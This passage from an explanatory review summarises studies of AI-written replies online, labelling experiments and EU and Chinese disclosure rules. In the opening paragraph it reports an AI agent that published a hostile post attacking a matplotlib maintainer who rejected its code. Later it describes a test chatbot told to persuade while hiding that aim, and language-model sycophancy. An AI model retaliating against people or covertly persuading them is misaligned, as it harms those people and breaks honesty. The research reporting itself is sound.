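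Machine text can also be openly hostile. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) is a first-hand account by a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a code change, and the volunteer closed the request because the project requires a human who understands any new code. The agent then published an angry post attacking the volunteer's character. This is a single case, but the volunteer notes that people give such agents a personality and let them run with little oversight. An agent's politeness therefore depends partly on whoever sets it up.

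### Whether readers feel warmer

Readers sometimes feel warmer after a machine reply. In the feeling-heard experiment, people felt more heard after reading Bing's replies than a stranger's. But they had described a problem and expected an answer. People who get a machine reply they didn't ask for may feel differently, especially if it is about something they did wrong.

Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, tested this in seven large Reddit forums whose moderators agreed to take part, including r/aww, r/india and r/socialskills. When moderators or an automatic filter had removed a user's comment and Perspective also rated it as toxic, the researchers invited the user to talk to a chatbot that "helps people to talk about their actions on the Internet". They randomly assigned those who agreed to either a private chat or a control group that heard nothing more.

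Of the 893 unpaid participants, 553 were assigned to a chat. The bots used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at first and GPT-4 later. One version told stories to show why the comment was harmful, another cited the forum's rules, and a third had no particular style. Many users found the bots condescending, especially when they told stories or cited rules. One user asked whether the bot's real purpose was "to piss me off". Another answered a long suggestion about civil behaviour with "This is silly and unnecessary."

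The researchers then rewrote the bots to be more casual and to ask about online behaviour in general. One new version opened by asking what makes an online conversation productive, and the other asked about something the user had done online and was not proud of.

| | Original bots | Revised bots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject of the invitation | The removed comment | How the user interacts on Reddit |
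| Users who accepted the invitation | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with some hostility | 29% | 11% |
| Conversations with some self-reflection | 12% | 34% |

Some of the reflective conversations were surprisingly personal. One user told the bot about being lonely and about getting insults after asking for help online. Another called the chat "cathartic". People who tried to provoke the bots often gave up, perhaps because the bots never got angry.

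The rewriting probably helped, but the table can't show by how much, because the new invitation attracted fewer people, who may have been easier to talk to, and the AI model also changed during the study. The study also had no human moderators sending the same messages, so it can't show whether people disliked the lecture itself or being lectured by a machine. Foote and colleagues suspect that stories and reminders about rules work less well when they come from a bot.

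#### No measurable change in behaviour

The researchers compared participants' public comments in the four weeks before and after the removal. Neither the original nor the revised bots significantly changed how toxic the comments were, how often moderators removed them, or how much people posted. Suspensions, which the researchers tracked only for the revised bots, did not change significantly either. Users who had reflected on their behaviour improved no more than those who had not.

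Foote and colleagues suggest that some people may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, or may have sincerely wanted to change and failed. Another possibility is that the most reflective users rarely posted toxic comments and so had little room to improve. People with a more toxic history were more likely to be hostile to the bot, which supports this last explanation.

The researchers did not run an equivalence test, so the bots may have had a small effect that the study missed. But the experiment shows that a good conversation with a chatbot is weak evidence that someone will treat other people better afterwards.

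### Whether the discussion becomes warmer

This is the least supported of the three claims. The main evidence comes from *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026), a study of r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. The study covers about 6.9 million posts and comments from the three months before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, and from the same months a year earlier. The earlier year is the comparison group in a difference-in-differences analysis, which allows for seasonal changes.

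They measured political slant by how often a comment used phrases typical of Democrats in Congress, such as "gun violence", or of Republicans, such as "gas prices". After ChatGPT's release, liberal-leaning users' comments became more liberal and conservative-leaning users' comments more conservative. The shift was only about 0.003 on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers call it substantial because it would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side, but such a small shift has that effect only because most comments have very similar scores.

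Comments that looked AI-assisted tended to lean towards the view they were answering. Wang and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. When users replied to political allies, this reinforced the shared view. When they replied to opponents, it moderated the disagreement, though less strongly.

Over the same period, comments became slightly more civil. The average toxicity score was 0.173 on a scale from 0 to 1 and fell by about 0.002. A separate hostility score, based on how close a comment's words are in meaning to "hate", averaged 0.504 and fell by about 0.004. Both changes are about 1% of the average, too small for readers of the forum to notice. The study also found no notable change in how much anger, fear, surprise or sadness the comments expressed, so it is evidence of slightly fewer insults at most, not of more warmth.

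#### Polite machines or politer people

Polite AI comments would lower the forum's average toxicity even if everyone else wrote as before. To rule out this explanation, Wang and colleagues used a detector to estimate the probability that a person had written each comment, set aside the 30% with the lowest scores as AI-assisted, and repeated the analysis on the rest. Hostility and toxicity still fell, whether people were replying to allies or opponents. The fall was clearer among the most active users, whose writing showed little sign of AI use. The researchers conclude that polite AI comments may have changed the forum's norms, leading people to write more politely themselves.

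But the detector is too weak to support this conclusion. OpenAI built it in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2, a much older model. On average, it gave comments only a 28.6% probability of being human, although three-quarters of the period studied came before ChatGPT existed. The average comment was also only 34 words long, which gives a detector little text to assess. The comments classed as human could therefore include many AI-assisted ones, whose politeness would be mistaken for a change in people's behaviour.

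AI comments are also unlikely to have changed a large forum's manners within three months. La Cava and colleagues found that clearly machine-written comments were rare on Reddit, even in the two years after this study ended. Active users also posted about 50% more comments per month after ChatGPT's release than the previous year's pattern would suggest. If these users barely used ChatGPT, it probably didn't cause the increase, so something else that winter may have affected how people behaved.

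To check whether something else caused the polarisation, the researchers tested for a similar shift as if ChatGPT had come out three weeks, six months or a year earlier, and found none. This helps to rule out the November 2022 midterm elections as the cause, but it can't rule out events after the release, such as the long fight over electing a Speaker of the House in January 2023.

#### Positive summaries and the posts that follow

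If warm machine text made other people's writing warmer, Weibo's positive AI summaries should have made later posts more positive. *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content* tests this with 2,209 hashtags that had a summary and 2,728 that did not. It compares posts from before and after each hashtag's last appearance on the trending list, over seven days.

Neither positive nor negative summaries had a significant effect. Under hashtags with positive summaries, sentiment changed by 0.041 points less than under hashtags without them. A rough 90% interval based on the published standard error runs from about −0.11 to 0.03. Even the top of this range is very small compared with the 0.59-point gap between the summaries and the posts they were based on.

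The test measures the effect of making a summary available, but many people may never have read one. In late 2024, users had to open the hashtag, scroll down to a folded summary and click on it. The researchers also suggest that people come to Weibo to read one another's posts, and may accept only the parts of a summary that match what they already believe. By May 2025 Weibo had given the summaries their own tab on its website, so the summaries may now have more influence.

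## What a disclosure must say to change a reaction

Most of the labels described so far told readers only that an AI wrote the text. They often lowered people's opinion of the author but seldom affected how much a policy argument changed people's views. A disclosure can also name whoever runs the bot, explain its purpose, describe the technology or warn readers to be careful. Readers may react differently to each of these, and not always as the label's designers hoped.

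### Disclosing what a chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared an AI label with no label and found that the label made almost no difference to persuasion. A third group in their experiment learned what the chatbot was trying to do.

The 1,500 British participants each discussed one of 60 policy issues with the same chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers instructed it to win support for the policy with facts and evidence, and to hide that it was trying to persuade. They chose issues on which an earlier study had found people fairly easy to persuade, so that there would be an effect for a label to weaken. The chatbot couldn't adapt to the disclosure because its server had no information about which group a participant was in.

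One group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group first saw a card with the EU's official badge for AI-generated content and had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds. Banners above and below the chat then repeated the message. The third group saw the same card with a highlighted box, which warned that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion" and named the position it would argue for. The card also said the chatbot had been told to hide this aim, and quoted its instructions.

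| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label plus intent and instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 509 | 494 | 497 |
| Average rise in support for the policy (0–100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Participants who openly disagreed in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The first two groups in the table differ by half a point, but the gap almost disappears after adjusting for the issue and each person's starting opinion. The label also passed the equivalence test described earlier.

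The adjusted estimate was about three standard errors from each of the test's bounds, so a true effect as large as either bound would be very unlikely to produce this estimate (p = 0.002). The researchers set the bounds at 3.7 points because this was about 0.15 standard deviations in their pilot data, but the test would also have passed with bounds as narrow as 2.1 points. The label could still have removed up to about a sixth of the chatbot's effect.

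Disclosing the intent and instructions made a much larger difference, cutting the shift in opinion by 6.83 points compared with the label alone (95% interval 4.40 to 9.26). The estimated shift was smaller on all 60 issues, but the statistical method pulls the estimate for each issue towards the overall average, which would hide an issue where the disclosure did nothing.

### Persuasion knowledge

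Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain the result with persuasion knowledge, a person's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them and how. The psychologists Friestad and Wright proposed in 1994 that people learn to recognise the tactics of advertisers and salespeople, and respond more critically once they notice them. On this account, a disclosure changes people's reactions when it reveals a motive they hadn't spotted, which the label "AI-generated" does not do.

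The measurements fit this explanation. Participants rated statements such as "My conversation partner was trying to influence my opinion on the policy" on a seven-point scale. The AI label did not raise their agreement, while disclosing the intent raised it by 0.71 points compared with the label. People who knew the intent also said they had argued back more in their minds. They found the chatbot more manipulative and rated it 5 points colder out of 100, but they were not significantly angrier.

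Participants gave these ratings after reporting their final opinion, so the ratings can't show that the awareness caused the resistance. The participants who saw no disclosure also scored about 4.6 out of 7 for persuasion knowledge, so many had already noticed that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. The third group also learned that the chatbot had orders to hide its aim. That is close to catching someone in a deception, and it may explain much of the group's resistance. The card disclosed the purpose, the method and the concealment together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A campaign whose bot had no orders to hide its aim might lose less influence through disclosure.

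Some people may also have reported a smaller change of mind because they didn't want to seem easily led after such a plain warning.

It is also unclear whether halving the effect is an improvement. The card told people why the chatbot was arguing, but not whether its claims were true, so they could have resisted its good arguments as well as its bad ones. Someone who ignores a correct statistic because a campaign supplied it is not better informed. The disclosure also led participants to find the campaign's methods less acceptable and to support stronger penalties for the campaign. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments and other institutions might want to use chatbots to inform people, and would face the same reaction.

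### Why a label may matter more in a thread

The AI label gave these participants almost no new information, since 98% to 99% of each group, including the group without a label, said they had talked to an AI chatbot. In the unlabelled group, 29.5% falsely remembered seeing a label. Of the people shown the label, 97.8% recalled it correctly, so it was large enough to notice.

Suppose that learning the truth had eliminated the persuasive effect for everyone who hadn't realised they were talking to an AI. Only about 2% of people in this experiment hadn't realised, so the average shift would have fallen by about 0.25 points, too little for the study to detect. In a comment thread where half the readers mistake a machine reply for a human one, the same reaction would reduce the average shift by more than 6 points. This is an extreme case, but it explains why a null result from a chat experiment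 is weak evidence about comment threads.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that their results don't show whether labels are useful on AI-generated content in feeds, where people may not know who or what produced it.

A label in a thread might still not weaken persuasion. In the experiments by Gallegos and Boissin, the labels changed many people's idea of who had written the text, but opinions still moved about as much. Readers would learn more from a label in a thread, but they may not care who wrote a reply when they are judging an argument about policy. An intent disclosure might also work differently there. Someone scrolling past a reply is unlikely to read a card of instructions, so a platform would have to fit the same information into a few words beside a username.

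### Simple and detailed labels

In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested two lengths of label for AI-generated content. In June 2025 they randomly assigned 60 students at a high school in Henan province, China, to see content with no label, a simple label or a detailed one.

Each student looked at six replies from a social bot and six news posts with AI-generated images while a device tracked their eyes. For the replies, the simple label was "AI social bots" beside the account name. In the detailed version, moving the cursor over the label also opened a box with the words "Powered by a large language model to enable automated responses." For the news posts, the simple label stated that the image was AI-generated. The detailed one included an explanation that the AI had learned from a large number of images and the words "Please carefully discern."

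| | Simple label, compared with none | Detailed label, compared with none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bot replies | More trust in the bot and more willingness to interact with it | No significant difference in either |
| News posts with AI images | Less trust in the content | Less intention to share |

The students who saw the detailed label on bot replies also trusted the platform less than those who saw the simple one.

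The rise in trust is surprising because AI labels in the feeling-heard experiment made people feel less connected to whoever replied. In interviews, some students said that a label made them more comfortable with a comment because its source was clearer, but one found labelled bots disappointing because there was "no real person responding, only robots". Attitudes may also differ by country. The researchers cite a 2025 survey in which 87% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the US.

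The reaction to the news labels is easier to understand, because in earlier experiments labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the claims the images illustrated. One bot reply in the study, a remark about courage, made no factual claim that readers could doubt.

These results are suggestive at best. Only 54 questionnaires were usable, about 18 per group, and a comparison that small can reliably detect only a difference of nearly a full standard deviation. The researchers also tested many outcomes, so some were more likely to appear significant by chance. They found that simple labels worked better for light internet users and explanations worked better for heavy ones, but that comparison splits the small groups further.

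The design also doesn't separate the effects of length and content. The detailed news label was longer, more technical and included a warning, and any of these could have reduced sharing. Readers had to take an extra action to read the detailed bot label. A better comparison would add one element at a time, starting with those that give readers a reason to judge the reply differently. These may include who is paying for the reply, but probably not how a language model works.

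### When a label makes false claims more credible

Labels can also change a reaction in the wrong direction. In the spring of 2024, researchers showed 433 people in China eight Weibo-style posts about food safety and disease prevention. GPT-4 wrote them all from articles on an official rumour-debunking site. Four gave correct information and four repeated the rumours. Each post appeared at random with or without a red label, "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". Participants rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5.

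The label lowered the credibility of correct posts by about 0.2 points and, judging by the published coefficients, raised the credibility of false posts by about 0.7. The credibility gap between them therefore shrank by about 0.9 points. The researchers had expected the label to make people more careful, so that they would trust false posts less and correct ones more.

The researchers suggest that this crossover happens because people associate machines with objectivity. This machine heuristic would make a false claim that sounds factual more believable. The label also removes the sense that a human expert stands behind a correct explanation.

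The same pattern could appear without anyone trusting a machine more. In a pretest, the researchers had kept only correct posts that scored above 3.5 and false ones that scored between 1.5 and 2.5. If the label distracted people from the content, or made them less sure of their judgement, their ratings would move towards the middle of the scale from both sides. But that explanation doesn't account well for why the false posts moved so much further than the correct ones.

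The best design for a label depends on which of these explanations is correct. If people overrate machines, the label should include a reminder that AI makes mistakes, but a longer warning could make things worse if the label draws attention away from the content.

Participants also saw labelled and unlabelled posts side by side, so they may have taken a missing label as a sign that a human had written the post. Some of the apparent penalty for labelled correct posts could be a bonus for the unlabelled ones. Feeds that label posts inconsistently would have this problem too.

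The finding rests on only four posts of each kind, and the posts had no usernames, likes or comments. Other experiments have found a more uniform penalty. Altay and Gilardi's readers, for example, doubted headlines labelled as AI-generated whether or not they were true. The study's researchers think China's more favourable view of AI may explain the difference, but they had no comparison group elsewhere. Participants who disliked AI penalised the correct posts more and, on food safety, gave the false posts a smaller boost.

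### What the law requires

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) changed parts of the Act in July, but the law firm Cobalt notes that the extra time for high-risk systems did not delay these duties. The exception is the duty to put machine-readable marks on generated content, which companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to meet.

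The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list bots on social networks among the systems that must make clear they are AI. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Applied to the kinds of machine reply described at the start, they give roughly these results:

| Machine reply | Duty under Article 50 |
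| --- | --- |
| A bot that comments under its own name | The provider must design it so that people it interacts with know it is an AI. |
| An assistant that users tag in a thread | The same, unless this is obvious to the people involved. |
| An agent that answers from someone's account | It must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it acts. |
| Chatbot text that a private person posts | None for the person who posts it. |
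| Chatbot text that a company or professional posts | They must label it if it informs the public on a matter of public interest, unless someone has checked its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. |

The Commission reads the exception for obvious cases narrowly. It says people may know chatbots exist and still not recognise one, and that "almost no doubt" should remain about whether the other party is a machine. Terms and conditions don't count as disclosure, and neither does calling a bot an "assistant". Stating that "this system uses LLMs" is not enough either, so a platform that kept only the technical half of the label in Henan would have a problem. One prominent notice will usually suffice, but the Commission expects reminders where people may be distressed, might form an attachment or are seeking advice on health, law or money. Companies that break the rules can be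 fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

The largest gap concerns private individuals who paste in a chatbot's answer. The chatbot did not interact with the reader, and the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. According to Conventus Law, a draft of the guidelines would not have exempted someone who shared a deepfake of a local mayor to criticise the mayor's policies. The final version lists deepfakes that individuals spread on social media in a personal capacity as exempt. The chatbot's provider must still mark its text in a form that software can read, but readers can't see these marks. The guidelines encourage platforms to preserve the marks, but the Act does not make platforms responsible for content they merely pass on.

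The Act also exempts systems that researchers build and use solely for science. An undisclosed experiment like the one on r/changemyview might therefore fall outside Article 50, although it would still have to meet research ethics standards.

China issued labelling rules in March 2025 that took effect that September. They require companies that provide AI services to mark generated content, and people who post such content to declare it. On paper, a Weibo user who posts a condolence written by a chatbot must say so, while a private user in the EU need not. The Chinese rule covers the kind of AI reply that readers are least able to spot, but it relies on people to report themselves, and others may think less of those who do.

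### A right to know, or a label that works

One argument for disclosure, which doesn't depend on experiments, is that people may want to know whether a person is behind a reply before they spend time answering it, confide in the sender or feel grateful. The Commission makes this argument when it calls disclosure a "right to be informed" and links it to autonomy and human dignity. On this view, a label serves its purpose even if it doesn't change anyone's opinion.

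The studies by Wenger and colleagues show the practical value of such a right. Participants chose the human reply more often than the AI's, which they could do only because the researchers told them which was which. Experiments on persuasion can't detect this benefit because they don't let people choose whom to hear from.

The other argument is that lawmakers also promised results. The Commission says that informing people should help them avoid relying too much on AI and adjust their trust to fit what they are reading. It also describes transparency as a way to reduce manipulation and misinformation. The evidence for these effects is poor. An AI label did not reduce the influence of a chatbot secretly instructed to persuade. In the Chinese experiment on health posts, a label made it harder for people to tell true posts from false ones.

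A legally required label can do harm if officials treat the problem as solved, even though its defenders could fairly say that the law sets only a minimum and that nobody expected a label to stop propaganda. Labels also hurt honest writers, who lose standing when they disclose. If the only benefit is that readers know AI wrote the reply, that knowledge has to justify the writers' loss. It does so more easily when the reply is to someone who is grieving than when it gives a library's opening hours.

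Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want the law to cover purpose as well as identity. Their model is the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to label political ads and name the sponsor. In a thread, the equivalent might be a tag reading "AI, run by" a named campaign and stating its aim. The rule that agents must disclose whom they act for already covers part of this, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment did not test a sponsor's name separately. They also acknowledge that a statement of purpose depends on the honesty of whoever writes it, and want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. People running a covert influence campaign would not comply, so the rule would mostly restrain organisations with a reputation to lose.

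Many machine replies don't argue for a position, and their purpose is harder to state on a label. Weibo said it introduced its bot Comment Robert partly to make ordinary users more active. A label reading "Weibo runs this bot to encourage you to post" would be accurate, and it might change how people feel about a friendly comment more than the word "AI" does.

The evidence from live threads is too thin to predict how people will react to a disclosure. The Weibo studies can't isolate the effect of a tag, because they had no untagged replies from the influencers' agent to compare. The chatrooms run by Vuk and colleagues came closer, but the participants were paid strangers and each discussion lasted ten minutes. Article 50 may help fill this gap. If a platform starts tagging bots for its European users but not for others, researchers could compare how often the two groups reply to the same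 accounts before and after the change.
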